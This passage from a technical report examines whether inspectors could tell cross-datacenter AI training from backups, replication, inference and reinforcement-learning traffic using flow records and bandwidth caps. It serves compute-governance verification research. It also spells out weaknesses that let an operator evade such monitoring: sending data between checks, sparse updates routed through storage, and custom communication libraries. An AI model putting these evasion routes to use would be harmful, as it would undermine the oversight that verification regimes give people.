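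Ordinary backups also run on a regular schedule, but their size usually varies with the amount of data changed each day. A nightly backup of 100 TB would fill a 400 Gb/s link for 33 minutes. Storage traffic inside datacenters tends to be uneven. For example, nacicankaya cites documentation of DeepSeek's file system that shows peaks of about 40 GB/s and an average of about 3 GB/s.

Datasets move less often. A text collection of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 TB at 4 bytes per token and would cross a 400 Gb/s link in 20 minutes. A video collection of 10 petabytes would take more than two days. Such transfers flow one way and follow no fixed schedule. According to Fierce Network's *AI 'elephant flows' challenge networks, Backblaze data shows*, a single GPU that loads data draws 8 to 10 Gb/s, and a customer may run 30 or 50 in parallel, which would total 240 to 500 Gb/s. These loads come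 in bursts because customers may rent a cluster for only four hours or a day and have to bring in the data, do the work and take out the results within that time.

### What operators report about their networks

*Effingo* (Nawrot and Morton, 2023) describes Google's internal bulk copy service, which moves data to survive the loss of a disk or a site, to keep data close to users, and to shift storage from full clusters to emptier ones. Typical transfer rates were terabytes per second, and the patterns sometimes changed rapidly. GIXtools' *Google’s scientists lift lid on Effingo at Sigcomm 2024* (2024) puts the total at more than 1.2 exabytes (1.2 million TB) per day.

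That is an average of about 111 Tb/s over the whole network. Synchronizing the trillion-parameter model at every step would add 1.4 percent to this traffic in each direction, and synchronizing every 500 steps with DiLoCo would add 0.003 percent. An inspector who had only the company-wide total could not notice the DiLoCo run. It would be easier to notice on a single link, which carries a small part of the total.

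The way Effingo plans its copies may also help an inspector tell replication from training. To place a file in several European clusters, the service can send it across the Atlantic once and then copy it from the first European cluster to the others. If copying from one source is slow, it can switch to another replica. The endpoints of replication at Google therefore depend on where copies already exist and how busy the network is, while sites that train together with a fixed all-reduce keep exchanging data with the same partners. An inspector would need flow records to use this difference.

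*AI Impact on Backbone*, @Scale's summary of a talk by Meta engineers, reports that replication, the need for fresh data and inference across regions increased traffic by 30 to 50 percent. The engineers had first expected AI traffic to stay mostly within datacenters. Because several permitted causes like these can increase traffic at once, a sudden rise in volume is weak evidence of pooled training.

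Meta responded by placing work closer to its data, scheduling bulk transfers and prioritizing some traffic. Scheduling makes an inspector's job harder because it moves large copies into chosen hours, which gives permitted traffic some of the regularity that would otherwise point to training.

How much unrelated traffic shares a link with training depends on the network's design. According to *10X Backbone* (Meta, 2025), Meta has one backbone that connects its datacenters to the places where it hands traffic to outside carriers, and another, called Express Backbone, that connects the datacenters to each other. An inspector on Express Backbone would not see most of the traffic to and from users. *GGN* (Alimi, Balkanay and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google, by contrast, is merging two wide-area networks, B2 and B4, partly because of demand from AI.

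Routing also affects what a tap on one fiber records. Express Backbone consists of several parallel networks, called planes. *Express Lane to Efficiency and Reliability* (Iqbal, Neganov and colleagues, 2026) describes new controls that divide traffic unevenly among the planes and redirect it quickly after a failure. The traffic on one fiber can therefore jump even when no application has changed its behaviour. An inspector would have to add up the traffic on all the planes between two sites before looking for a pattern.

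### Links built for training across sites

Some operators say they build links for pooled training. Microsoft's site near Atlanta, which began operating in October 2025, connects directly to a sister site in Wisconsin. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the dedicated fiber between them allows "nearly real-time model training" across sites. Microsoft says it built them so far apart because of the availability of land and power. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that the company delivered more than 120,000 miles of new fiber across the United States in a year.

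These links carry much more than synchronization traffic. Microsoft says the network will also support Copilot, its AI assistant, and lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation among the tasks it distributes across sites. The company can reassign its chips from one task to another as demand changes. A link may therefore carry pooled training one month and mostly inference the next, so an observer can infer little about its traffic at any given time from a label such as "AI network".

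Meta's links for AI clusters have even more capacity for their length. In 2025, the capacity between one pair of sites on its new AI Backbone was twice that of the global backbone Meta had built over the previous ten years. The first of these connections are under 150 kilometers long, short enough to need no amplifier stations. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes the network for a one-gigawatt cluster spread over several buildings and gives capacities of 16 to 48 petabits per second between two regions.

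Synchronizing the trillion-parameter model at every step would use a ten-thousandth of 16 petabits per second. Meta presumably wants chips in different buildings to exchange data almost as freely as chips in the same one, without first adding up gradients at each site. Capacity on this scale is a clue to training, because replication and customers' requests have never needed so much between two places. An inspector could detect such capacity from construction work and equipment orders before any data flowed. The clue works only for operators that build such links, which low-communication training does not require.

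The design of these links affects how easily they can be tapped. Each fiber pair on the AI Backbone carries 64 signals of 800 Gb/s, or 51.2 Tb/s. At that rate, 16 to 48 petabits per second would require roughly 300 to 900 fiber pairs, compared with the few fibers that leave a typical site. Meta has also moved its backbone's long-distance optical transmitters from separate boxes into the routers, which removes a cable that would have been a convenient place for a tap. However, Meta secures the connections between regions with MACsec, which leaves the volume and timing of frames visible.

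Google probably has similar traffic. The trade publication Converge Digest reports that the company's training and inference increasingly span several clusters, buildings and campuses. All of these accounts describe fiber and capacity but contain no recordings of the training traffic. They therefore confirm that pooled training is common at the largest companies, but cannot show what its traffic looks like on a link.

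### Public measurements

No comprehensive public measurement of traffic between commercial datacenters, broken down by purpose, appears to exist. The nearest equivalent comes from ESnet, which connects the laboratories of the US Department of Energy. ESnet publishes how much data its largest pairs of sites exchange in a year, and can sometimes identify the purpose. For example, it attributes all of the 37.5 petabytes that went from the University of Chicago to a network hub in Indiana to experiments at the Large Hadron Collider. ESnet carried 1.77 exabytes in total in 2024, an amount that Google's copy service moves in about a day and a half. However, annual totals contain no timing information, and scientific traffic may not resemble that of an AI company.

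A smaller but more relevant data set comes from Backblaze, which rents out online storage and records how much data it exchanges with other networks. Backblaze's *Network Stats for Q2 2026* (2026) compares the traffic patterns of different kinds of customer at one point in its network during May 2026, using samples taken every ten minutes.

Neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, exchanged between 200 and 350 Gb/s with Backblaze. Their traffic followed business hours and varied to a similar degree in both directions. Outgoing traffic to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, jumped irregularly between 50 and 150 Gb/s. Traffic from regional internet providers was more predictable and peaked at 400 to 500 Gb/s every day. The neocloud traffic involved few addresses, each of which stayed connected for a long time and moved a lot of data. Large flows that persist between the same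 few endpoints are therefore normal for AI customers who keep their data with another company.

The data also give an idea of how hard training traffic would be to detect. In one published hour, Backblaze sent one network between 71 and 74 Gb/s and received about 4 Gb/s from it. Even in this quiet hour, the outgoing rate varied by about as much as DiLoCo with 500 steps would add on average. A 2 TB burst from plain DiLoCo would add 27 Gb/s to the average for a ten-minute sample, and the next burst would follow about eight samples later. A single burst would not stand out from the irregular traffic to hyperscalers. But a month contains more than 500 bursts, and averaging over them should reveal the pattern if the interval is constant and nothing else follows the same rhythm. The four-minute cadence of the Streaming DiLoCo example would not be visible, because every sample would include at least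 two of its transfers.

This data set covers only one storage company's traffic. Little or none of it is likely to be synchronization, which passes directly between clusters or through storage set up for the purpose. Backblaze also does not know what its customers do with their data. *What Network Data Can and Can’t Tell Us About AI Infrastructure* explains that Backblaze can see volumes, endpoints and the persistence of connections but cannot infer causes from them. Traffic might concentrate in one region, for example, just because GPUs are available there. The company also warns that one quarter of data cannot separate a lasting trend from short-term experiments. A detector tuned on these figures would have an unknown false-alarm rate on a link between two AI datacenters.

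### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make training traffic look like permitted traffic. A model attempts many tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Generating the attempts, or samples, is ordinary inference, so a developer can put the trainer at one site and generate samples at others. The trainer sends fresh weights to the other sites, and they send back text. The link carries no gradients, and its traffic looks like replication in one direction and inference in the other.

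*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from a run of this type. A central cluster trained a 32-billion-parameter model while volunteers around the world generated the samples. For each round of training, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems in mathematics and programming, 4,096 answers in all. The new weights, 62 GB, took an average of 14 minutes to reach all the volunteers, at about 590 Mb/s. In the main run, the trainer took about 21 minutes per round, and enough checked answers for a batch had arrived 29 minutes after the broadcast.

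The volunteers and the trainer didn't have to wait long for these transfers, because the volunteers kept generating answers with slightly outdated weights and the trainer worked on answers from up to two rounds earlier. Large transfers could therefore spread over much of each round instead of coming in short bursts as they do in plain DiLoCo.

The text sent back was far smaller than the weights. Answers were meant to be 2,000 to 10,000 tokens long. At an average of 6,000 tokens and 4 bytes per token, 4,096 answers total about 100 MB, roughly 1/600 the size of one copy of the weights. Even if every answer had reached the maximum of about 32,000 tokens, the text would have totaled about half a gigabyte. These estimates leave out the scores and the data for checking the volunteers' work, which were in the same files.

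Jaghouar and colleagues report that generating samples, which took place away from the trainer, used about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them. They expect the ratio to grow as tasks become harder. Because the ratio is close to four to one, an operator with five datacenters, each capped at 10,000 chips, could train at one site and generate samples at the other four, with all 50,000 chips contributing to one model.

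For the trillion-parameter model, sending full weights at 2 bytes per parameter every 22 minutes would average 12 Gb/s to each sampling site. A site with 10,000 GPUs that generates 10⁷ tokens per second would return 0.3 Gb/s of text alone. The return traffic grows with the number of GPUs at the site while the weights stay the same size, so at 100,000 GPUs the text would reach 3.2 Gb/s and traffic in the two directions would be less uneven.

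Full weights are the easiest form of this traffic to recognise. A two-week run that transfers them every 22 minutes would send more than 900 copies, all the same size. A site that only serves customers does not need a new copy of a large model that often. The frequency of weight updates is therefore a better sign than their size or direction. However, a company that retrains a recommendation model at one site and refreshes it elsewhere every few minutes would produce the same pattern for a permitted purpose.

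Operators also have good reason not to send full weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99 percent of the weights a sampling site uses do not change from one step to the next. Trainers usually keep precise weights at 4 bytes each, but the model computes with copies rounded to 2 bytes. A weight has to change by about 1/256 of its value before the rounded copy changes. Most updates are much smaller, because reinforcement learning is unstable at all but very small learning rates. The small changes add up in the precise weights until they are large enough to change the rounded copies.

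The trainer can therefore send only the rounded weights that have changed, along with their positions, and the sampling site ends up with exactly the same weights as if it had received a full copy. Miahi and Belilovsky tried this over the public internet with models of 7 billion parameters. Updates averaged 108 MB, compared with 14 GB for a full copy, and went out roughly every six minutes on links of about 400 Mb/s. The models improved by about 50 percentage points on tests of mathematics and programming.

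At the same ratio, an update of the trillion-parameter model would shrink from 2 TB to about 15 GB. Sent every six minutes, it would average 0.3 Gb/s, less than any of the synchronization methods calculated for that model. This assumes that an equally small share of weights changes in a model more than 100 times larger than any Miahi and Belilovsky tested. The updates would also vary more in size. In Miahi and Belilovsky's controlled tests, the share of unchanged weights varied by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Because only about 1 percent of weights change, that makes the size of the updates vary by roughly 20 to 40 percent.

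Commercial developers already train in this way. The software company Cursor trained its programming model Composer 2 with a reinforcement learning system that spanned several regions, according to its *Composer 2 technical report*. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* states that the samples came from three or four clusters around the world and that the system sent compressed updates instead of the full model. Fireworks AI supplied the inference for this run and also serves models to ordinary customers. Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, according to machinelearningatscale's *Cursor Composer 2 report deep dive*, so compressed updates are in use at the scale of the example.

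*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes how the inference clusters in this run rebuilt the weights from a chain of changes kept in ordinary cloud storage, so the updates did not have to travel directly between the trainer and the samplers. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) presents another system that can pass sparse updates between clusters through shared storage. As with Covenant-72B, flow records would show only traffic to and from the storage, which would look like database replication. With two companies involved, an inspector of one company's private links might see none of this traffic.

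The traffic is easier to recognize if the trainer itself is split between two sites. In reinforcement learning, the two halves have to synchronize often, because the samplers keep using the last shared version of the model and their answers become too outdated if the interval is long. Miahi and Belilovsky could run three of their models for 8 steps between synchronizations, but one became unstable beyond 4. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each trainer sent 1.8 GB per synchronization after compression. In proportion, the trillion-parameter model would need about 230 GB in each direction. An operator can avoid this exchange by keeping the trainer at one site, if that site has enough chips.

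A rule against pooled training would therefore have to state whether a site that only generates samples counts as taking part in training. If it does, the inspector has to distinguish samples for a trainer from answers for customers. An operator may also store the customers' answers and train on them later.

### Signs that permitted traffic shares with synchronization

Checkpoint copies resemble synchronization more than any other permitted traffic does, and they share more signs with it than reinforcement learning does. An inspector who required all four signs would therefore flag some permitted backups and miss most reinforcement learning with remote sampling.

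| Traffic | Equal volumes | Repeated transfer size | Regular cadence | Lasts for months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text inference | Roughly, if only bare text crosses the link | No | Daily cycle only | Yes |
| Image and video output | No | No | Daily cycle only | Yes |
| Attention caches | No | No | Daily cycle only | Yes |
| New weights for serving sites | No | Yes, for the same model | No | No, minutes per release |
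| Checkpoint copies | Only if two sites store each other's | Yes | Yes | Yes, while training lasts |
| Scheduled backups | Only if two sites store each other's | Roughly | Yes, often daily | Yes |
| Dataset moves | No | No | No | No, minutes to days |
| Reinforcement learning with full weights | No | Yes | Yes, every few minutes | Weeks or longer |
| Reinforcement learning with sparse updates | No | Roughly | Yes, every few minutes | Weeks or longer |

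## Recognising training jobs from flow records in working clusters

Cloud providers already recognise training from metadata, because they need to find out why a customer's job has slowed down and usually cannot see the customer's code. One slow chip can hold up all the others, since they wait for it at every synchronization. *MEGATRACE* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues) describes a job on 4,096 GPUs that lost 18 percent of its speed because of a temporary software problem on a single GPU. Without a tool for locating such faults, operators need several hours to find one.

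Network traffic helps reveal faults in a training job because a healthy job's traffic repeats. *MegaScale* (2024), an account of training on more than 10,000 GPUs, states that each step should produce a similar traffic pattern, so a sharp drop or unusual fluctuation suggests a fault. If the traffic stops altogether, the system starts recovery without waiting for an error message.

Some diagnostic tools collect their data on the training machines. Jiao and colleagues' tool, Megatrace, intercepts calls to NCCL, Nvidia's software library for all-reduce and similar operations, and reads the settings of the training run when the job starts. *Mycroft* (2025) also describes tracing at the level of these operations. An inspector with only metadata could not use either tool. Other systems work from traffic alone, and they are the best evidence so far that metadata can reveal training.

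### From flow records to a training timeline

LLMPrism, which researchers at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong presented in 2025, reconstructs what a training job is doing from its flow records. The records must show which machines exchanged data, when each flow started, how long it lasted and how large it was. The reconstruction has four stages.

LLMPrism can find training jobs by grouping GPUs that communicate. This works because GPUs exchange data when they train the same model but have no reason to when they belong to different customers. If GPU A sends data to B, and B sends data to C, all three probably belong to one job.

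Flow records miss part of the communication. Standard tools can often capture traffic between servers, but links inside a server, such as Nvidia's NVLink, are difficult to inspect without special hardware (*The Life of a Token*, 2026). According to *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a typical training server has eight GPUs, each with its own network card, and traffic between servers runs only between cards in the same position. Without the traffic inside servers, one job could therefore look like eight separate groups to an outside observer. A provider can join the groups because it knows which GPUs share a server.

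**Dividing the traffic into steps.** For each pair of GPUs, LLMPrism examines the gaps between consecutive flows. If flow k starts at time t_k, the gap is:

g_k = t_(k+1) − t_k

The gaps within a burst might be 2, 3, 2 and 3 milliseconds, followed by a gap of 8,000 milliseconds while the chips compute. Change-point detection looks for places where a series of numbers departs from its recent pattern, such as this long gap. The provider does not need a single threshold for all customers, which would be hard to set because the length of a step depends on the model, the batch and the number of GPUs.

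**Telling data-parallel from pipeline traffic.** LLMPrism counts how many different flow sizes occur between two GPUs. In pipeline traffic the same size keeps recurring, because the activations of each microbatch are normally the same size. Data-parallel traffic carries gradients, which tend to be sent in pieces of several sizes because the parts of a model differ in size. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) supports the general idea that each way of dividing up training has its own operations, message sizes and synchronization points.

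Data-parallel synchronization comes at the end of a training step, so the end of its burst marks the boundary between two steps. Once LLMPrism has found these boundaries and identified the flows that belong to the pipeline, it can build a timeline of when each GPU was communicating and when it was probably computing. The timeline makes it easy to spot a GPU that repeatedly finishes late.

From one minute of flow records, LLMPrism found 19 training jobs among 2,880 GPUs. If every GPU was in use, the jobs averaged about 150 GPUs each. The error in the reconstructed timelines was below 0.3 percent, which would be less than 90 milliseconds for a 30-second step. The system has been running on a production platform since October 2024.

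An inspector with the same records could calculate an upper limit on the computation that went into a model by multiplying the number of GPUs in the job by its duration and by the speed of the chips. The inspector would not need the operator to say how many models it was training or how it had divided them among its chips.

### Working from throughput alone

Flow records are not always available. Liu and colleagues' system, SkeletonHunter, works with a training service at Alibaba Cloud that has more than 40,000 GPUs and runs about 2,000 jobs at a time. Customers' programs run in isolated software environments called containers, and collecting details of individual connections would have required changes inside the containers. SkeletonHunter therefore uses only the throughput of each network card, recorded once per second.

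The system is meant to find network faults by sending test packets between GPUs. Testing every possible path would take too long, so it first infers which paths the training job uses. For example, a job with 512 GPUs might train eight copies of a model, each spread over 64 GPUs. The copies perform the same computation on different data, so GPUs in the same position in each copy send bursts of traffic at nearly the same times.

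SkeletonHunter finds these matching cards with a short-time Fourier transform, which shows how strongly each frequency is present in a signal and how this changes over time. A clustering algorithm then puts cards with similar frequencies into the same group, subject to three constraints:

- The groups should be as equal in size as possible.
- The total number of cards must be divisible by the average group size, rounded to a whole number.
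- Two cards from the same server cannot be in the same group.

In the example, this should produce 64 groups of eight cards. The group size is the number of copies, and 512 divided by the group size is the number of GPUs per copy. Small differences in when the bursts start then give the order of the pipeline stages, because the first stage always bursts before the second.

This works even though one reading per second hides most of the detail. The bursts appear to peak at about 15 Gb/s, but the cards can carry 200 or 400 Gb/s and send at close to full speed. A burst that raises a one-second reading to 15 Gb/s on a 200 Gb/s card therefore lasts only about 75 milliseconds. The readings can't show the shape of a burst that short, but they show how often bursts come.

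Other researchers measure traffic much more finely, at the scale of microseconds. A study by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, in the programme of the computer systems conference ASPLOS (2026), uses such measurements to monitor training. Like LLMPrism, their approach is non-intrusive. At one reading per microsecond, a 75-millisecond burst would give 75,000 readings, which could help separate the exchanges within a step. This detail would help an inspector less with low-communication training, where synchronizations can be minutes or hours apart.

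Liu and colleagues report 98.2 percent precision (the share of reported faults that were real) and 99.3 percent recall (the share of real faults that the system reported) for finding network faults. They don't give a comparable figure for how often the inferred job structure was correct. The high recall is indirect evidence that it usually was, since a system that left out many of the paths in use would have missed faults on them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they counted missed faults from customers' complaints.

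SkeletonHunter also uses information from the provider's control system that an inspector may not have, namely which containers belong to each job and how many GPUs the customer requested. LLMPrism has to find the jobs first, so its results are better evidence of whether an outsider could recognise them.

### When many flows share a port

Both methods follow individual GPUs or their network cards. An inspector at an encrypted link is more likely to see a single total for many machines. The closest published equivalent to this combined view is FlowPulse, which finds faulty network links from the number of bytes arriving at each switch port.

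Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPulse*, start from the observation that an all-reduce involves the same machines and the same amount of data in every training step. If the network spreads packets evenly over all available paths, each port should therefore receive nearly the same number of bytes each time. When one machine sends d bytes to another through s switches, f of which have failed links on that route, each remaining switch carries:

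d / (s − f)

A new fault changes the division, so the count differs from the expected one. The same arithmetic would apply to parallel fibers between two sites if the operator spread packets over them in this way. A tap on one of 16 fibers would record a sixteenth of each burst, or a fifteenth if another fiber failed.

Krebs and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated network with 32 switches connected to machines and 16 more connecting those switches to each other. FlowPulse could detect a fault that affected only 1 percent of a link's traffic, so the normal variation between steps must have been small. They count bytes over the whole all-reduce instead of measuring peak speed because, if some machines start late, the peak changes but the total stays almost the same. An inspector could also count the bytes in each burst, which should be a steadier sign than its peak speed.

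But FlowPulse has two advantages that an inspector would lack. The communication software labels the packets of each all-reduce with the number of the training step, so the switch can count exactly those bytes. The network also gives these packets priority, because other traffic would disturb how the switches spread them. A tap outside the encryption would record a single total for the labelled packets and all other traffic.

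How much this matters depends on how steady the other traffic is. Training the trillion-parameter model with plain DiLoCo sends a burst of 2 TB in 40 seconds, and we assume the link has room for other traffic during the burst. If that other traffic varies by 3 Gb/s from one burst to the next, as Backblaze's did in its quiet hour, the total changes by 15 GB, less than 1 percent of the burst. If it varies by 100 Gb/s, like Backblaze's traffic to the largest cloud companies, the total changes by 500 GB, or 25 percent. Backblaze's figures are ten-minute averages, so the variation over 40 seconds may well be larger.

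### What an inspector could use on a link

An inspector who can see the addresses of individual machines could answer the main question almost entirely by grouping GPUs that communicate. If GPUs at one site regularly exchange large flows with GPUs at another, and the flow records inside each site connect these to thousands more, LLMPrism's first stage would put both sets of GPUs into the same job. The inspector would need records from inside the sites as well as from the link, because the GPUs at each site may add up their gradients first and send the total through only a few machines.

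Storage makes the grouping less reliable. Two clusters that train separate models but save checkpoints to the same storage servers would end up in one group. The inspector could leave out the storage servers, but would then miss clusters that exchange updates through storage, as the participants in Covenant-72B did. Providers are less likely to have this problem inside a cluster, where a separate network often carries the traffic between GPUs.

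When encryption merges all flows into one stream, most of the methods no longer work in their published form:

| Method | Information it needs | What remains in a merged stream |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping GPUs (LLMPrism) | Source and destination of each flow | Nothing, since all packets have the same two endpoints |
| Finding steps from gaps (LLMPrism) | Start times of flows between two GPUs | Gaps in the whole stream, if the link is otherwise quiet |
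| Counting flow sizes (LLMPrism) | Size of each flow | At most the total size of a burst |
| Matching network cards (SkeletonHunter) | Throughput of each card | One combined series, possibly with a visible cadence |
| Comparing byte counts (FlowPulse) | Bytes per step, with labelled packets | Total bytes, including other traffic |

Even a modest amount of customer traffic would hide the gaps between training bursts. If the link carries 1,000 customer requests per second at random times, the average gap is about a millisecond, and the eight-second pause between two training bursts no longer shows up in the record. An observer could still use change-point detection to look for jumps in volume. A DiLoCo burst that fills a 400 Gb/s link for 40 seconds would be easy to find, but a fragment of Streaming DiLoCo that crosses at 4 Gb/s could be lost in ordinary fluctuations.

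The cadence has a better chance of surviving. If r_i(t) is the traffic from card i and b(t) is again the permitted traffic, the inspector records:

x(t) = r_1(t) + r_2(t) + … + r_N(t) + b(t)

If every card's traffic repeats with the same period, so does their combined traffic. A Fourier transform of x(t) could therefore reveal the period even though the inspector cannot tell the cards apart. The signal weakens if the cards send at different times and fill in each other's pauses, or if the period drifts, and encryption at the optical layer removes it completely.

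Low-communication training also requires a much longer recording than LLMPrism used. One minute covers two steps of 30 seconds, but the trillion-parameter model's bursts under plain DiLoCo are 83 minutes apart. A randomly chosen minute would have about a 2 percent chance of including any part of a burst. Recording ten bursts would take about 14 hours.

SkeletonHunter matches cards by the timing of their bursts, without knowing where they send their data. This suggests another test, in which an inspector would compare throughput readings from inside two datacenters, without using the link, to see whether bursts at both sites stay aligned. Sites that synchronize at every step would stay aligned throughout training, while two separate jobs whose ten-second steps differ in length by only 0.1 percent would drift apart by a whole step in less than three hours.

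This test would be weaker for low-communication training, in which the sites rarely or never have to pause together. Liu and colleagues evaluated their system within a single production cluster, so its accuracy across sites is unknown.

### The missing false-alarm rate

LLMPrism and SkeletonHunter were built for platforms whose customers come to train models. They were designed to find which GPUs belonged to a job and where it had slowed down, and their developers could mostly assume that the job was training. The published results therefore do not show how often the methods would mistake inference or storage traffic for training. On a platform where 99 percent of jobs are training, a detector that labelled every job as training would be right 99 percent of the time, but it would be useless on a link with mixed traffic.

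Some of LLMPrism's stages would probably also detect jobs other than training. A large model serving customers may be spread over several servers, and its GPUs also exchange data through all-reduce, so grouping GPUs that communicate would find this job too. The later stages might then reject it because its traffic lacks regular steps, but one would need to test them on known inference jobs to know how reliably they do this.

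Even a training platform has some unusual jobs. Liu and colleagues warn that SkeletonHunter may infer the wrong structure when a customer starts a group of containers only to debug a model or test communication software. New ways of dividing up a model can also produce patterns that the system does not recognise. They suggest checking over time whether the inferred structure still matches the bursts. They also suggest letting customers who use unusual methods switch off the monitoring, which makes sense for a cloud provider but not for an inspector.

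The customers also had no reason to disguise their traffic. Most used standard communication libraries for their speed, and Liu and colleagues attribute much of the regularity they found to those libraries. An operator that wanted to evade a rule could write its own libraries.

Regular bursts can also occur without any training. In *Reconstructing LLM Training Workloads*, Vogt, Yang and colleagues (2025) programmed a network switch to imitate training traffic so that engineers could test networks without renting a GPU cluster. In one setting, the switch sent 100 Gb/s for two seconds out of every nine. Each burst contained 25 GB, the same as a fragment in the Streaming DiLoCo example. The prototype reproduced the planned timing and intensity, but did not yet imitate the full behaviour of the network connections used in training. An inspector who sees only volume and timing could mistake such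 a test for a training run.

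## Controlled experiments that separate training from inference by traffic

Engineers who monitor a commercial cluster can't always be sure what a customer is running. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the workloads and can compare training and inference on the same machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) did this in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* to test a proposal for verifying agreements on AI. The proposal would cap the data rate between small groups of chips at a level that is enough for inference but far too low for training.

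### Two servers and one cable

The cluster had two servers, or nodes, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs. A single Ethernet cable with a capacity of 100 Gb/s, or 12.5 gigabytes per second (GB/s), connected them. A program on each node counted the bytes and packets that the node sent and received.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained two language models across the nodes, Llama 3.1 8B and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion parameters. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, with each node training alone for 500 steps at a time. For inference, they used models to answer questions and generate images and five-second videos.

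| Workload | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Conventional training | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo, 500 steps | None most of the time, with bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with longer gaps between bursts |
| Text answers | About 10 kB/s |

In one comparison, training averaged only about 1 GB/s but still produced 100,000 times as much traffic as text inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate a similar ratio for the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1. If each training step took ten seconds, each copy of the model would have to send and receive on the order of 100 GB/s of gradients, while a group of 72 GPUs running inference needs about 1 MB/s.

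The conventional runs sent more data than two sites would need to exchange. They used fully sharded training, in which each GPU stores only part of the model and fetches the rest from other GPUs as needed, so the cable carried weights as well as gradients at every step. An operator with a slow link between its sites would keep a whole copy of the model at each site, so that the weights would not have to cross the link.

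The DiLoCo run is closer to what an inspector might face. It reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Synchronizing an 8-billion-parameter model once takes 16 GB in each direction at 2 bytes per parameter, so 100 GB covers at most about six synchronizations. That is too few to test whether an inspector could recognise the run by the timing of its synchronizations.

The monitor also recorded too coarsely to show most of the timing. It took a reading every 15 seconds, and the graphs show five-minute averages of about 20 readings, while the exchanges within a training step last only milliseconds. Conventional training alternates between pauses and bursts near the cable's full speed, but the graph shows a flat line at about 2 GB/s. Bursts at 12.5 GB/s for 16 percent of the time would produce the same average.

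DiLoCo's bursts are far enough apart to show up separately, but averaging makes them look slower and longer than they are. A five-minute average of 0.2 GB/s is 60 GB in total, which the cable could carry in about five seconds. The experiment therefore tests detection by volume. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose ordinary monitoring software because readings every millisecond would have required a custom system with closely synchronized clocks.

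### Two alarms and what sets them off

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose one alarm for traffic above 1 MB/s and another for more than 2 GB in an hour. Conventional training and DiLoCo both produced traffic at least 150 times the first threshold. The three kinds of inference stayed below that threshold once the models were in place.

The first alarm checks the rate only at the end of each 15-second period, so an operator could send data between checks. The hourly alarm counts that data too, and it is the stricter of the two for steady traffic, because 2 GB an hour averages only 0.56 MB/s.

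Image generation comes close to both limits. If it ran at its peak rate for a whole hour, it would send 2.5 GB and set off the hourly alarm. The test used one request every two seconds, and at twice that rate the peaks would reach about 1.4 MB/s and set off the first alarm as well. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend adjusting the limits to the number of requests and the size of the output, so an inspector would have to know what kind of service each group of chips provides.

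Loading a model exceeds the limits by much more. A node needs the weights before it can answer questions, and the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model in the text test take up 140 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. Loading them over the cable at 1 MB/s would take 39 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest averaging over longer periods, allowing rare bursts, or having a server that the inspector trusts check the weights before passing them on. Allowing rare bursts would also help an operator that trains with DiLoCo, which sends its traffic that way. The inspector could still tell model loading from DiLoCo training by the direction of the traffic.

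The same threshold can serve as a hard limit. At 1 MB/s, one DiLoCo synchronization of the 8-billion-parameter model would take about four and a half hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that this would keep the training runs they tested from finishing in a reasonable time. Slow sampling is not a problem for a hard limit, because the equipment never sends faster than the limit.

However, their monitor is software on the operator's own machines, and they call it trivially easy to fool. They report that in 2026 Amodo, which has also built network tap prototypes, prototyped a bandwidth limiter that works on each tray of a server rack. It uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors, so it doesn't have to run on the processors it is meant to restrict. The prototype is evidence that a limiter can be built close to the chips, but it doesn't show which limit would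 suit real workloads.

A suitable limit depends heavily on the service. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* considers a group of 72 GPUs that serves a model with 6 trillion parameters. Text prompts would need at most 5 to 6 MB/s, including web protocol overhead, but image-heavy prompts could need 30 to 60 MB/s. The design sets the cap at 125 MB/s in each direction to leave a margin. Per GPU, that is about 14 Mb/s, compared with 4 Mb/s for Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two-GPU nodes. Lucid Computing has not yet built this system or tested it against attacks, and its figures come from an AI-generated analysis, so they are weaker evidence than measurements.

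Sarbakysh and Moskvin are open about how much they left out. They did not test:

- inference spread over dozens of GPUs, or the caching that production services use to save computation
- reinforcement learning, or methods that train only a small part of the weights
- the many small experiments that take up much of a developer's computing power
- other uses of AI chips, such as weather simulation
- versions of DiLoCo that send less data

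The comparison also left out storage and replication traffic, such as backups, checkpoint copies to another site and dataset transfers. The most similar traffic it included was model loading, which exceeded the threshold. Operators copy data between datacenters all day, so an alarm set at this threshold would go off constantly on those links even if nobody was training.

The thresholds have not been independently tested. Sarbakysh and Moskvin set them largely by looking at graphs of these same runs, so it is unsurprising that the inference tests produced no false alarms. To estimate a false-alarm rate, they would have to apply the thresholds, unchanged, to workloads they had not used to set them.

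### Classifiers that learn from encrypted traffic

A threshold uses one number, such as the traffic volume per second. Researchers who study encrypted internet traffic usually train a classifier instead, which is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort recordings into categories. A classifier can combine many features of a recording, including patterns that a person would not notice on a graph.

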